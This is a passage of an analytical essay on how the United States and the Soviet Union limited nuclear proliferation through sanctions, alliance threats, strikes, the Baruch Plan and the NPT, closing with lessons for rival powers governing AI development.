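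Scholars disagree about how well American pressure worked. In *Roundtable Review 15-35*, Craig, Amadae and colleagues (2024) debate a book by the political scientist Rebecca Davis Gibbons that gives the United States much of the credit for limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. Tom Sauer objects that the number of nuclear states has risen from five to nine since the Non-Proliferation Treaty was signed, which is a failure if every new one is a danger. Gibbons replies that many people expected a far steeper rise and that the regime dissuaded some states from acquiring weapons. Campbell Craig, who introduces the exchange, guesses that there would be more nuclear states without the regime, but he agrees with Sauer that the failure of those earlier predictions proves little.

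American governments tried to limit the number of nuclear-armed states. They began with Britain, their partner in building the first bomb, by cutting off promised cooperation soon after the Second World War. Britain tested its own bomb in 1952 anyway. *The End of Inhibition?* (Anderson, Bell and Tretter, 2023) describes how the United States has since used alliances, sanctions, civilian nuclear deals, sabotage and threats of preventive war. It is harder to show which governments held back because of this pressure and which would have held back anyway.

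### Sanctions that deter before anyone imposes them

Miller's 2014 doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, attributes most of the decline in new nuclear programmes to the American threat of sanctions. From the 1970s, Congress passed laws under which a country pursuing nuclear weapons risked losing American economic and military support. Miller argues that states relying on that support mostly stopped trying. The states that went ahead had little American support to lose, so the sanctions Washington then imposed usually failed.

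An example with invented numbers illustrates this selection effect. Suppose 20 states are tempted to build a bomb, and 16 of them depend heavily on the United States. Without a threat of sanctions, half of each group start a programme, ten in all. With a credible threat, two independent states still start one, but only one dependent state does, because it doubts that the United States will act. The United States sanctions all three, and the dependent state gives up. Sanctions have failed in two cases out of three, yet only two programmes survive instead of ten. Anyone who looked only at the three sanctioned states would badly underrate the policy, because they would miss the seven programmes that the threat deterred.

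Miller tested this with statistics and archival research. He found that countries that relied on American support were less likely to seek nuclear weapons after the sanctions policy began in the late 1970s. He also found that sanctions were largely ineffective once Washington imposed them, but that the threat of sanctions deterred enough countries to account for much of the decline in proliferation over time.

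The failure of imposed sanctions would also fit the simpler theory that sanctions do not work. Miller's case therefore depends on the change among dependent states, but other things also changed for them in the 1970s. After India's nuclear test in 1974, the main suppliers of nuclear technology began to coordinate their export rules, and more states were joining the NPT. Both changes would have hindered a country that bought its reactors from the West, whatever it thought about sanctions.

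Successful deterrence is also hard to detect, because a government that never wanted a bomb looks much like one that dropped the idea out of fear. Programmes that started and then stopped provide better evidence. Miller expects sanctions to end such a programme if the state depends on the United States and had underestimated the chance of punishment. States could easily make that mistake in the 1960s and early 1970s. Washington applied its non-proliferation policy selectively until the Chinese and Indian tests made American officials fear that each new nuclear state would push its neighbours to follow.

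### Allies under threat of abandonment

In *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (2015), the political scientist Gene Gerzhoy studied a harsher threat, to stop defending an ally. He argues that Washington secured West Germany's nuclear restraint by making American protection conditional on it. A common explanation is that the American nuclear guarantee left West Germany with no need for a bomb. Gerzhoy finds this incomplete, because an ally that faces a dangerous enemy may doubt its protector and want a bomb as insurance. In his account, the threat works if the ally cannot defend itself alone and believes that the protection will continue if it complies.

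West Germany signed the NPT in 1969. One case cannot show how often alliance coercion works, and this one was unusually favourable to the enforcer. West Germany had the Soviet army on its border and had already promised its allies in 1954 that it would not make nuclear weapons on its own soil.

South Korea faced a similar threat a few years later. It began a secret weapons programme in the early 1970s, after the United States withdrew one of its two infantry divisions from the country. It also negotiated to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium from spent reactor fuel. American officials warned that the purchase would endanger loans for a power reactor and South Korea's military relationship with the United States. Seoul joined the NPT in 1975 and gave up the French plant early the next year. Sukin (2023), in a review of *The Hegemon's Tool Kit*, thinks threats to withdraw American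 military support probably played an important part in Seoul's decision to join.

The American troop withdrawal had helped create South Korean demand for a bomb, which American threats then suppressed. That demand has returned as North Korea's arsenal has grown. In April 2023, the United States promised South Korea closer consultation on nuclear matters and more visible deployments of American forces, and South Korea reaffirmed its commitment not to acquire nuclear weapons. Anderson and colleagues interpret this as the United States having to offer more for the same restraint.

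Taiwan started its nuclear weapons programme after China's first nuclear test in 1964, and by the mid-1970s it was running a Canadian-supplied research reactor well suited to making plutonium. It relied on the United States for arms, reactor fuel and much of its export trade. Under American pressure in 1976 and 1977, Taiwan promised not to extract plutonium, but some of the work continued. In 1988, a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist who had been informing the CIA left for the United States, which then made Taiwan shut the reactor down. The United States had strong leverage throughout, but it needed a spy to learn that some of the work had continued.

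### Where the leverage failed

Pakistan also depended on American aid, though less completely. It began its programme after losing a war to India in 1971, and India's nuclear test in 1974 made the programme more urgent. Washington persuaded France to cancel the sale of a plutonium extraction plant, but Pakistan was also pursuing uranium enrichment, with designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan had taken from the Netherlands. The Carter administration cut off aid in April 1979. That December, Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, and the United States needed Pakistan as a route for arming the Afghan resistance. It waived the ban on aid in 1981 and approved a package of $3.2 billion.

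During the 1980s, when cutting off aid to Pakistan might have mattered most, the United States provided it in return for Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan. In 1990, after the Soviets had withdrawn, President George H. W. Bush declined to certify that Pakistan had no nuclear device, and most aid stopped. By then Pakistan could build one, and it tested several in 1998.

North Korea had far less to lose. It traded little with the United States and relied on China for food and fuel. Its artillery could also shell Seoul if anyone attacked. The United States got further by offering benefits. Under the Agreed Framework of 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil, two power reactors and an easing of sanctions.

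The freeze lasted eight years. Miller describes how it ended in *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), a commentary for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The United States repeatedly delayed the promised benefits, and North Korea started a secret enrichment programme, which he thinks violated the spirit of the deal. After the deal collapsed, North Korea left the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

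| Country | What the United States could withhold | What weakened the threat | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Troops, arms, reactor loans | Little, once Washington linked them to the programme | Joined the NPT in 1975 and gave up the French plant in 1976 |
| Taiwan | Arms, reactor fuel, export trade | Secrecy | Accepted limits in the 1970s and shut the reactor in 1988 |
| Pakistan | Military and economic aid | American need for Pakistan's help in Afghanistan | Tested in 1998 |
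| North Korea | Little besides promised fuel, reactors and sanctions relief | Chinese support and the threat to Seoul | Tested in 2006 |

Anderson and colleagues conclude from such cases that, for enforcement to work, the enforcer must be strong compared with both its target and any other power that might help the target. The political scientist Vipin Narang calls building a bomb under a powerful state's protection "sheltered pursuit". China sheltered North Korea in this way, and the United States itself sheltered Pakistan for most of the 1980s.

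### Getting states to sign

Gibbons studies a less dramatic kind of pressure in *The Hegemon's Tool Kit* (2022), the book under debate in the roundtable. It explains why states joined the NPT and accepted later additions to it. Gibbons ranks American methods, and Shaw (2022) illustrates the ranking in *Beyond Nonproliferation Hegemony*. The lowest is diplomacy that takes little effort, such as messages from embassies. Above that come direct requests from one national leader to another, then inducements such as help with civilian nuclear technology, and finally coercion, such as threats to withhold other aid.

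How high Washington must climb depends on how far a state's preferences and values already match those of the American-led order, which Gibbons calls its "embeddedness". Highly embedded states should need only diplomacy, and antagonistic ones may need coercion. She follows five countries through three decisions:

- Japan, Indonesia, Egypt and Cuba deciding whether to join the NPT
- Japan, Indonesia, South Africa and Egypt deciding in 1995 whether to extend it indefinitely
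- Japan, Indonesia and Egypt deciding whether to accept the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access

Gibbons concludes that American effort explains these decisions better than security needs, domestic politics or the fairness of the treaty. In 1995, for example, Indonesia wanted concessions, including American support for a ban on nuclear tests, in return for extending the treaty indefinitely. Washington persuaded South Africa not to back Indonesia, and the treaty's members agreed to the extension without a legally binding commitment from the nuclear powers. Cuba finally joined the NPT in 2002, apparently because it feared attack after the American official John Bolton claimed without proof that it had a biological weapons programme. Egypt refused the Additional Protocol despite American pressure.

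Shaw points out that joining a treaty and deciding against a bomb are different choices, the first often made by diplomats and the second by defence officials. Of Gibbons's five countries, only South Africa had built nuclear weapons, and it dismantled them before joining the treaty. Her cases therefore show American influence over treaty membership more clearly than over the number of bombs.

Other reviewers think the ladder misjudges when the United States uses coercion. Sukin notes that Washington threatened South Korea, a valued ally, although the theory reserves threats for antagonists. Israel, which is close to the United States, never joined the NPT. Miller is persuaded by the book that the United States played a central role, but he thinks it plays down coercion, especially in 1995. His own work suggests that threats against friends should be common because friends have the most to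 lose.

Inducements also lose value when other countries offer them. In talks with Vietnam in 2014, American negotiators had to settle for a non-binding statement that Vietnam would not enrich uranium, because Japan and Russia were both ready to sell it reactors with fewer conditions. Anderson and colleagues report that the United States supplied four of the 33 foreign-built power reactors begun since 2000, while Russia and China together supplied 19.

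### Bombing nuclear facilities

Governments have also tried to destroy nuclear programmes they could not stop by other means. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, 2010) compares cases between 1941 and 2000 in which states could have attacked another state's nuclear facilities. It finds that states were more likely to attack, or seriously consider it, when they had already fought the target, when the two states' foreign policies diverged sharply, and when the target was highly autocratic. Threats to withdraw aid or protection carry least weight under these same conditions.

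In *Attacking the Atom* (2011), the same two scholars found that some past attacks had delayed the target's nuclear programme. Attacks can also backfire, as one did in Iraq. In 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad, which France had supplied. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that the raid forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical path but also triggered a secret weapons programme that had not existed before.

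American bombing during the 1991 Gulf War missed much of Iraq's nuclear programme. Inspectors found and dismantled it afterwards, helped by a Security Council resolution and Iraq's defeat. Syria is a better example for supporters of bombing. Israel destroyed a reactor there in 2007, and Syria is not known to have rebuilt it. These cases are too few and too different for the average effect of past attacks to tell us much about the next one.

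### What happened to states that disarmed

Iraq dismantled its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes after the Gulf War, but severe sanctions stayed in place. In 2003, the United States invaded and overthrew Saddam Hussein, largely because it mistakenly believed the programmes were still active. S. M. Amadae, another reviewer in the roundtable, cites the political scientist John Mueller's estimate that the war killed hundreds of thousands of Iraqis and thousands of Americans. She objects that Gibbons never shows that the benefits of the non-proliferation regime outweigh such harm.

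Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme in 2003 in exchange for sanctions relief and informal assurances about its security. Eight years later, the United States backed the NATO air campaign that helped rebels overthrow Muammar Gaddafi. NATO was responding to his attacks on an uprising, not to a nuclear violation, but that distinction would have been little comfort to a government deciding whether to disarm. North Korea's foreign ministry said at the time that the West had disarmed Libya to invade it.

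Miller argues that these cases and the American withdrawal from the Iran deal show a change in what limits American sanctions. Washington used to have trouble convincing other states that it would punish them, but now it has trouble convincing them that it will stop if they comply. In the earlier example's terms, q, the chance of punishment despite compliance, has risen.

The damage may be concentrated among adversaries. A government like South Korea's, which wants the alliance to last, has less reason to compare itself with Libya. Fear can still work without assurance, since Cuba joined the NPT while Washington was preparing to invade Iraq, although North Korea responded to the same events by leaving the treaty. No state has tested a first nuclear weapon since North Korea in 2006, so the lesson of Libya has not yet produced a wave of new nuclear powers, though it may have made the remaining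 hard cases more difficult to resolve.

### Iran after the strikes

The IAEA and Western governments say Iran had an organised nuclear weapons programme until 2003. Iran says its nuclear work has always been peaceful. The IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006. The council demanded that Iran suspend enrichment and, when Iran refused, imposed sanctions that grew heavier until 2010. *IAEA Referral to UNSC Revives a Two-Decade Dispute as War Complicates Diplomacy*, from the Iranian-American advocacy group NIAC, describes how Washington added its own sanctions that cut Iran off from trade with many other countries.

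In 2015, Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent in exchange for sanctions relief. The United States withdrew in 2018 and restored its sanctions, although the evidence showed that Iran was still complying. Iran later enriched uranium to 60 percent, which needs little further enrichment to reach the 90 percent typical of weapons. The renewed sanctions also did not stop Iran from selling oil. By 2022, according to Anderson and colleagues, it was selling more to China than in 2017, before the sanctions returned.

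In June 2025, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States joined in. The 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, as Cyprus Mail's *West presses Iran to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026) reports. Iran then barred inspectors from the bombed sites.

A wider war began on 28 February 2026, when American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. AFP, in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026), reports that Iran's nuclear facilities came under attack again during this war, but Cyprus Mail reports no major strikes on them since June 2025.

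The United States and Iran agreed a ceasefire in April and signed a memorandum on 17 June. The Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026) sets out its terms. Iran repeated its pledge never to build nuclear weapons and agreed at least to dilute its enriched uranium on site under IAEA supervision. The United States promised to end all its sanctions on Iran, and both sides renounced force. Fighting resumed about two weeks later, over shipping in the Strait of Hormuz. By 1 December, the American navy was blockading Iranian ports and talks had been deadlocked for months, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026).

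Nobody outside Iran knows the state of its nuclear programme. Before the 2025 strikes, the IAEA calculated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for up to ten weapons if enriched further. Inspectors have not been able to verify the stockpile since. On 28 October 2026, the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council that the agency had seen no effort to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities since June 2025, as quoted in La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026).

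However, the IAEA says it cannot rule out that Iran has diverted declared material from peaceful uses. In November, the agency reported regular vehicle traffic near the entrance to the tunnels at Isfahan where it believes Iran stores enriched uranium, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026). Iran declared another enrichment plant at Isfahan in June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit on the day the bombing began. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material, according to the Associated Press in the Los Angeles Times' *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Since February, its inspectors have visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr.

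Iran argues that inspections could help its enemies choose targets. It says the United States, as a member of the IAEA's board, would receive anything inspectors learn and could use it for another attack. It also objects to an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its programme. President Masoud Pezeshkian said on 4 December that Iran had come under attack three times during negotiations, according to Tiền Phong's *Tổng thống Iran kêu gọi Mỹ tiến hành vòng đàm phán mới*. The United States, Britain, France and Germany answer that no state may suspend its inspection agreement unilaterally and that nothing technical prevents the inspectors from returning. Iran might well want to hide its uranium anyway, but the attacks have given it a reason for secrecy even if it has nothing to hide.

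Pressure through the United Nations has weakened as well. On 9 September 2026, the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council again. Russia and China, which let the earlier sanctions pass, voted against the report and can veto any new sanctions. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) therefore describes council action as unlikely.

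President Trump has called bombing "the only answer" in the long term. So far it has dealt Iran's program a real setback by stopping enrichment at its known plants, but it has also left the outside world unable to monitor the uranium. If the strikes buried that stock for good, they may have delayed an Iranian bomb by years. If Iran can recover it and enrich it at a hidden site, the delay could be much shorter, and the IAEA might not know when it ends.

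### Would most states have stopped anyway?

Most countries never explored building a bomb, and many had no enemy that would justify one. The political scientist Etel Solingen explains restraint mainly through domestic politics. She argues that leaders whose hold on power depends on foreign trade and investment avoid nuclear programmes because such programmes would drive both away. Her explanation fits South Korea and Taiwan as well as Miller's does, since both countries were export economies. The two explanations also overlap, because sanctions threaten the trade that such leaders need.

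American protection also reduced demand for nuclear weapons. An ally under the American nuclear guarantee has less need for its own bomb, and may hold back more because of that protection than because of any threat. Gerzhoy's work shows how hard it is to separate the two, because Washington can threaten to withdraw its protection.

Norms may also have helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Maria Rost Rublee (2009), in *Nonproliferation Norms*, argues that the NPT helped turn the bomb from a mark of prestige into a mark of irresponsibility. She counts Sweden among her cases, while Anderson and colleagues list it among the countries that American policy coerced or persuaded. Both could be partly right. Norms alone don't easily explain Cuba, which stayed outside the treaty for more than three decades and joined when it felt threatened.

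Nuclear weapons are also hard to build, and they seem to have become harder. *Botching the Bomb* (Hymans 2012) counts seven countries that launched dedicated weapons projects before 1970. All seven succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that started later, only three had succeeded, and they took about 17 years. Hymans blames political leaders who mismanaged their scientists. Export controls probably also contributed by denying later projects equipment that earlier ones could buy, so American pressure probably accounts for some of the difficulty too.

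The evidence that American pressure worked is strongest for states such as West Germany, South Korea and Taiwan, which depended on American support. Neither technical difficulty nor lack of demand can explain why these three did not build nuclear weapons. They had the industry and the scientists to succeed eventually, and all three explored the option, with two starting secret programmes. The evidence is much weaker for the majority of states, which never tried, and for governments like North Korea's that could do without American support. China, the state that most proposals for limiting AI mainly aim to restrain, has its own nuclear weapons and does not rely on the United States for its defence.

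## Did the nuclear regime depend on one power alone?

The Soviet Union, like China today, was hard for the United States to coerce, but it helped write the NPT and pressed its own allies to join. If the treaty needed that help, the nuclear record is better evidence of what two enforcers can do than of what one can do. The United States had its best chance to act alone between 1945 and 1949, when no other state had the bomb.

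### The Baruch Plan

In March 1946, a group led by Dean Acheson, then under-secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, soon to head the US Atomic Energy Commission, proposed international control of atomic energy. Three months later, the financier Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version to the United Nations as the American offer. An International Atomic Development Authority would own every uranium mine, processing plant and enrichment plant in the world. Governments could run only harmless activities, and would need a licence for them. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), Baruch thought this would make verification fairly simple. Any national enrichment plant would break the rules, so inspectors would not have to work out what it was for.

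Baruch also wanted violators to be punished automatically, which went well beyond what Acheson and Lilienthal had recommended. Each of the five permanent members of the Security Council (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) can veto its decisions, and Baruch insisted that no veto should protect a violator from punishment. Delegates applauded his speech, but Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that many of them privately called this clause "unrealistic".

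Under Baruch's plan, the United States would disarm last. In *Evatt to Chifley and Makin*, Australia's foreign minister, H. V. Evatt, relayed the sequence to his own government. The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over what it knew about producing them only after the control system and its punishments were working. Washington would formally have been as open to punishment as any other member, but it would have kept its bombs while the authority took shape, and no other member could have made it give them up.

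The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, reported that Gromyko wanted a treaty to ban the production and use of atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks. Gromyko rejected the American plan outright on 24 July. Nuremberg Media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021) explains that the new authority would not have answered to the Security Council, where Moscow had a veto. It would have decided by majority vote, which the United States could count on winning.

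Each government wanted the other to take the risky step first. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory to inspectors, exposing its secret bomb project, while the United States was still armed. Gromyko's plan would have required the United States to destroy its arsenal before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building. Even after disarming, the United States would still have had scientists who knew how to make a bomb.

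A fairer sequence might not have won Soviet agreement. Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, and his spies had already obtained much of the American design. The Soviet documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that he and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely without necessarily believing that an agreement was possible or even desirable. In December 1946, the UN's atomic commission endorsed the American proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without the Soviet Union.

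### Why the United States did not force an agreement

The British philosopher Bertrand Russell thought the American offer was generous and wanted to back it with a threat. In articles and speeches between 1945 and 1948, he argued that the United States and its allies should press the Soviet Union to accept international control of atomic weapons, even at the risk of war. He expected the Soviet government to give way. If it refused, he thought, a war fought while only the United States had the bomb would be terrible but much less destructive than a later one in which both sides had it.

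Scholars still dispute how far Russell favoured war itself rather than only the threat of it. In a 1959 BBC interview, he said he had thought that war might become necessary if the Soviet Union kept refusing international control, and that nobody can make such a threat without being prepared to have the bluff called. His case depended on a forecast that nuclear war was likely without such control. No nuclear war has happened in the more than 75 years since the first Soviet test, which counts against the forecast but does not refute it, since a likely war can still fail to happen.

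The United States was also weaker than its nuclear monopoly suggests. It had about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 two years later, and stored them unassembled. In 1949, an American military committee estimated that a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would kill about 2.7 million people but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or stop the Soviet army from overrunning Western Europe. American forces had shrunk from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million in 1947, so they could not have stopped the Soviet army either.

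A smaller attack, aimed only at the Soviet bomb project, would have required better intelligence than the United States had. American agencies did not know where all the project's main sites were, and they thought they had more time. Shortly before the Soviet test of August 1949, the CIA still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a first Soviet bomb.

Many American officials also considered an unprovoked attack wrong, and they doubted that a public tired of war would support one. Their priority was rebuilding Western Europe, which an atomic war would probably have put under Soviet occupation. So the United States did not dominate the Soviet Union even when it was the only nuclear-armed state, because the Soviet Union could have retaliated against America's allies.

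### How two rivals came to enforce one rule

The superpowers did not start cooperating as soon as both had the bomb. At first, each saw advantages in having stronger allies. The Soviet Union helped China's nuclear programme in the 1950s. The United States resumed nuclear cooperation with Britain in 1958 and considered giving its other NATO allies a share in controlling nuclear weapons.

In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2015) argue that the United States and the Soviet Union changed their minds about the spread of nuclear weapons after seeing how it affected their alliances. France tested a bomb in 1960 and became a more difficult ally for Washington. China fell out with Moscow and tested its own in 1964. After that, both superpowers cared more about how nuclear weapons loosened their hold on their allies, and they became willing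 to make sacrifices to stop the spread.

The NPT was commonly explained either as a cartel in which the nuclear powers force everyone else to stay disarmed, or as a grand bargain in which other states give up the bomb in exchange for benefits. Coe and Vaynman built a game-theoretic model that combines the two. In their model, a few states want a bomb whatever others do, and the superpowers must coerce them. The superpowers can manage this only if most other states comply voluntarily.

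Enforcing nonproliferation takes two superpowers, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a bomb is worth 5 to a small state, and its superpower protector can withdraw support worth 8. The threat to do so works. But if the rival superpower offers replacement support worth 6, the state loses only 2 by defying its protector, so it builds the bomb. The protector has then failed to stop the bomb and lost an ally. Neither superpower will want to punish its own allies unless it expects the other not to take advantage, so the rival's most important contribution may be to withhold replacement support.

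Now suppose that the superpowers together lose 4 by coercing one state and gain 30 from a general halt. They come out ahead if they have to coerce seven states, but not eight. If 20 states are tempted to build a bomb, coercing them all would leave the superpowers worse off. But perhaps 15 of the 20 want a bomb only because they fear that a neighbour will get one. If those 15 expect the superpowers to stop the neighbour, they no longer need to be threatened themselves, and the superpowers still gain after coercing the remaining five.

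Coe and Vaynman call the superpowers' understanding "collusion" because the two reached it in private, sometimes disguised it and acted at the expense of other states. Their evidence for it comes from records of the treaty negotiations and a data set of how both superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply. From this evidence, they infer that the regime substantially reduced proliferation.

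Other research shows that the Soviet Union also restrained its own side. *Durable institution under fire?* reports that the Soviet Union put some pressure on Romania, whose nuclear ambitions worried Soviet leaders, and pushed Egypt to sign the treaty in 1968 and North Korea to join in 1985. The Soviet Union also offered South Korea and Taiwan no alternative when Washington was threatening them, though these anti-communist governments would have been unlikely to accept one.

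The superpowers sometimes worked together. After India's nuclear test in 1974, Henry Kissinger worried that the United States would look fussy if it alone demanded stricter export rules, so his staff suggested recruiting the Soviet Union first. *The Good Old Days of the Cold War*, by the non-proliferation specialists William Potter and Sarah Bidgood in War on the Rocks, describes how the two countries then helped set up what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their export rules. Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, explains that without such coordination, more suppliers enter the market and compete for buyers, and a state that wants a bomb can shop around.

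In August 1977, the Soviet Union discovered that South Africa was preparing a nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert. Moscow had little influence in Pretoria, so it gave its satellite evidence to Washington, probably at some risk to a spy in the South African navy. The United States confirmed the evidence and, with its allies, pressed South Africa to stop. South Africa abandoned the test but went on to build six bombs. Even this partial success would have been hard for either superpower to achieve alone, because the United States had the leverage to act on what the Soviet Union had found.

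The historian Leopoldo Nuti accepts that the superpowers colluded but disputes why. In his review for H-Diplo's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), he doubts that trouble with France or China was the main reason. He argues that the Soviet Union's growing ability to strike the United States made both sides want a more stable Europe. Moscow worried most about a West German bomb. A Soviet diplomat said privately that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious international tension, whereas a West German one could lead to a world war.

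Soviet behaviour towards India supports Nuti's account. In 1967 and 1968, Moscow resented Indian criticism of the NPT because it might encourage West Germany to stay out. By the time India tested a nuclear device in 1974, West Germany had signed, and a nuclear India could help balance China, so Moscow did not criticise the test. American tolerance of Pakistan's nuclear programme in the 1980s followed the same pattern. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020) also treats superpower arms control as part of a wider effort to contain challenges to the two powers' joint dominance. These accounts don't rule out collusion, but they suggest that each superpower enforced the rule mainly where a new bomb would harm its own interests.

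### What other states gained and how much say they had

Most NPT members did not face threats from a superpower over building a bomb. The Carnegie Endowment (2010) points out that the nuclear powers could not force all other states to give up their right to build one, so the rules had to satisfy those states' core interests.

The NPT attracted some governments mainly because it offered access to peaceful nuclear energy. Indonesia showed little interest in the treaty for much of the 1970s. Then it decided it wanted power reactors, just as American export rules were making them hard for non-members to buy. In August 1978, its research minister told parliament that joining would open the way to foreign help with nuclear technology. Indonesia was responding to an offer, but the United States had also made staying outside the treaty less attractive.

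Members also gained some confidence that their neighbours would not build the bomb. Verdier, in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, describes proliferation as a large number of prisoner's dilemmas between local rivals. The superpowers could change these local games with a mix of threats and bribes. Some regions also acted on their own initiative. Latin American states agreed on a nuclear-weapon-free zone in 1967, a year before the NPT opened for signature.

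Security guarantees went mainly to allies, through separate arrangements. Japan signed the NPT in 1970, but part of its ruling party wanted to keep the nuclear option open and delayed ratification until 1976. President Ford's administration helped overcome this opposition by reaffirming that the United States would defend Japan against nuclear or conventional attack. States outside the alliances received much less. In 1968, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain promised to seek help from the Security Council for any non-nuclear member of the treaty threatened with nuclear weapons, but each could veto that help.

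Non-nuclear states had started the process. Ireland called for an agreement in 1958, and the UN General Assembly adopted an Irish resolution in 1961. As Gibbons (2021) recounts, the superpowers began drafting only in the mid-1960s, after they had made up their minds about the dangers. Eighteen countries were then supposed to negotiate the text in Geneva, but the American and Soviet delegations wrote most of it together and regularly rejected proposals from non-aligned states. A Brazilian diplomat who took part later said he thought there had been no negotiations there.

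He was exaggerating somewhat, because other states did change the text. Mexico's proposals shaped the articles on peaceful technology, disarmament talks and regional nuclear-free zones. Italy and West Germany resisted a permanent commitment, so the treaty had an initial term of 25 years. In his doctoral thesis on the negotiations, *Into the bargain*, the historian Jonathan Hunt disputes accounts that attribute the treaty to superpower hegemony or to warmer American-Soviet relations.

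Smaller states also did some of the enforcing. Governments have had to decide on penalties themselves because the NPT does not mention sanctions, as Paul (1996) notes in *Strengthening the Non-Proliferation Regime*. Paul lists eleven cases of economic sanctions over nuclear safeguards that began between 1974 and 1983. The United States took part in seven. The other four were Canada against India, Canada against Pakistan, Canada against Japan and the European Community, and Australia against France. Paul judges that only the threats against South Korea and Taiwan succeeded, though Canada had moderate success against Japan and the European Community. Canada could achieve this without being a dominant power because it sold uranium and reactors that others wanted.

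The treaty's 25-year term gave non-nuclear states a second chance to bargain. In 1995, a majority of members could choose to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. A fixed period would have let non-nuclear states threaten to let the treaty expire if the nuclear powers did not disarm. Canada gathered more than a hundred sponsors for indefinite extension. South Africa, which Washington had persuaded not to back Indonesia's demands, proposed combining indefinite extension with stronger reviews of the treaty and a statement of principles, including a goal of completing a nuclear test ban by 1996. Arab states, notably Egypt, obtained a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. The conference then adopted the indefinite extension without a vote.

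The non-nuclear states had permanently given up their best bargaining chip in return for political promises, which critics say the nuclear powers have not kept. But many non-nuclear states also wanted the treaty to last, since a state whose neighbour has given up the bomb has its own reason to keep that commitment from expiring.

### Was American effort still decisive?

Gibbons accepts that others helped but argues in *The Hegemon's Tool Kit* that the regime "needed the United States to become widespread". Only a superpower with embassies almost everywhere, and aid and trade to offer, could persuade so many governments to join. American officials pursued even countries with no prospect of building a bomb. The US General Accounting Office explained in 1980 that each new member widened the gap between members and non-members by two, further isolating those outside. As late as 1988, the United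 States pressed Saudi Arabia to join after the kingdom bought Chinese missiles designed to carry nuclear warheads.

The Soviet Union had less reach than the United States. Hunt, whose thesis rejects superpower hegemony as the explanation for the treaty, still calls the Soviet role in promoting membership secondary, because the campaign depended on Washington's relationships around the world. One reviewer of *The Hegemon's Tool Kit* accepts this account for 1995 but thinks Gibbons underplays the Soviet role in the early ratifications, since American efforts alone would probably have achieved little in the Eastern Bloc.

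The events of 1995 are Gibbons's strongest evidence, because by then there was no Soviet Union to collude with. *A subtle call to greatness* goes further, arguing that having two superpowers made enforcement harder, since states that refused to join could play one off against the other. On this view, the United States had to wait until its rival collapsed before it could entrench a treaty that many states considered unjust.

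Coe and Vaynman can reply that the United States was extending a treaty that two superpowers had built. More than 170 states already belonged to it, and Russia also favoured making it permanent. When members gave IAEA inspectors wider access in the 1990s, Russia was less active than the United States but cooperated. So the evidence suggests that the United States led with Russian consent rather than enforcing the treaty against Russian opposition.

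The regime has had less success since Russia and China became more willing to oppose Washington. In 2010, American officials proposed making it harder for a state to build up civilian nuclear technology, leave the NPT and then make a bomb, as North Korea had done. Neither Russia nor China championed the idea, and it failed. Russia is also building reactors in Egypt, which still refuses the wider inspections. The Quincy Institute's January 2026 brief, *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, warns that competition between the great powers is eroding the regime that their cooperation once supported.

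Gibbons is therefore partly explaining something different from Coe and Vaynman. American effort probably decided how many states joined and how strict the inspections became. But it worked best when the other great power had its own reasons to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, or at least did not help the states that the United States was trying to stop.

### What two rivals could and could not do about AI

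The failure of the Baruch Plan is a warning for anyone who hopes to win the AI race and then set the terms, as Aschenbrenner proposes. The United States had already won the race for the bomb and offered to share its benefits, but the Soviet Union still preferred to build its own. Aschenbrenner could answer that superintelligence would be far more powerful than a few dozen bombs. Even so, a rival would have to trust the winner's promises when the winner had the least need to keep them.

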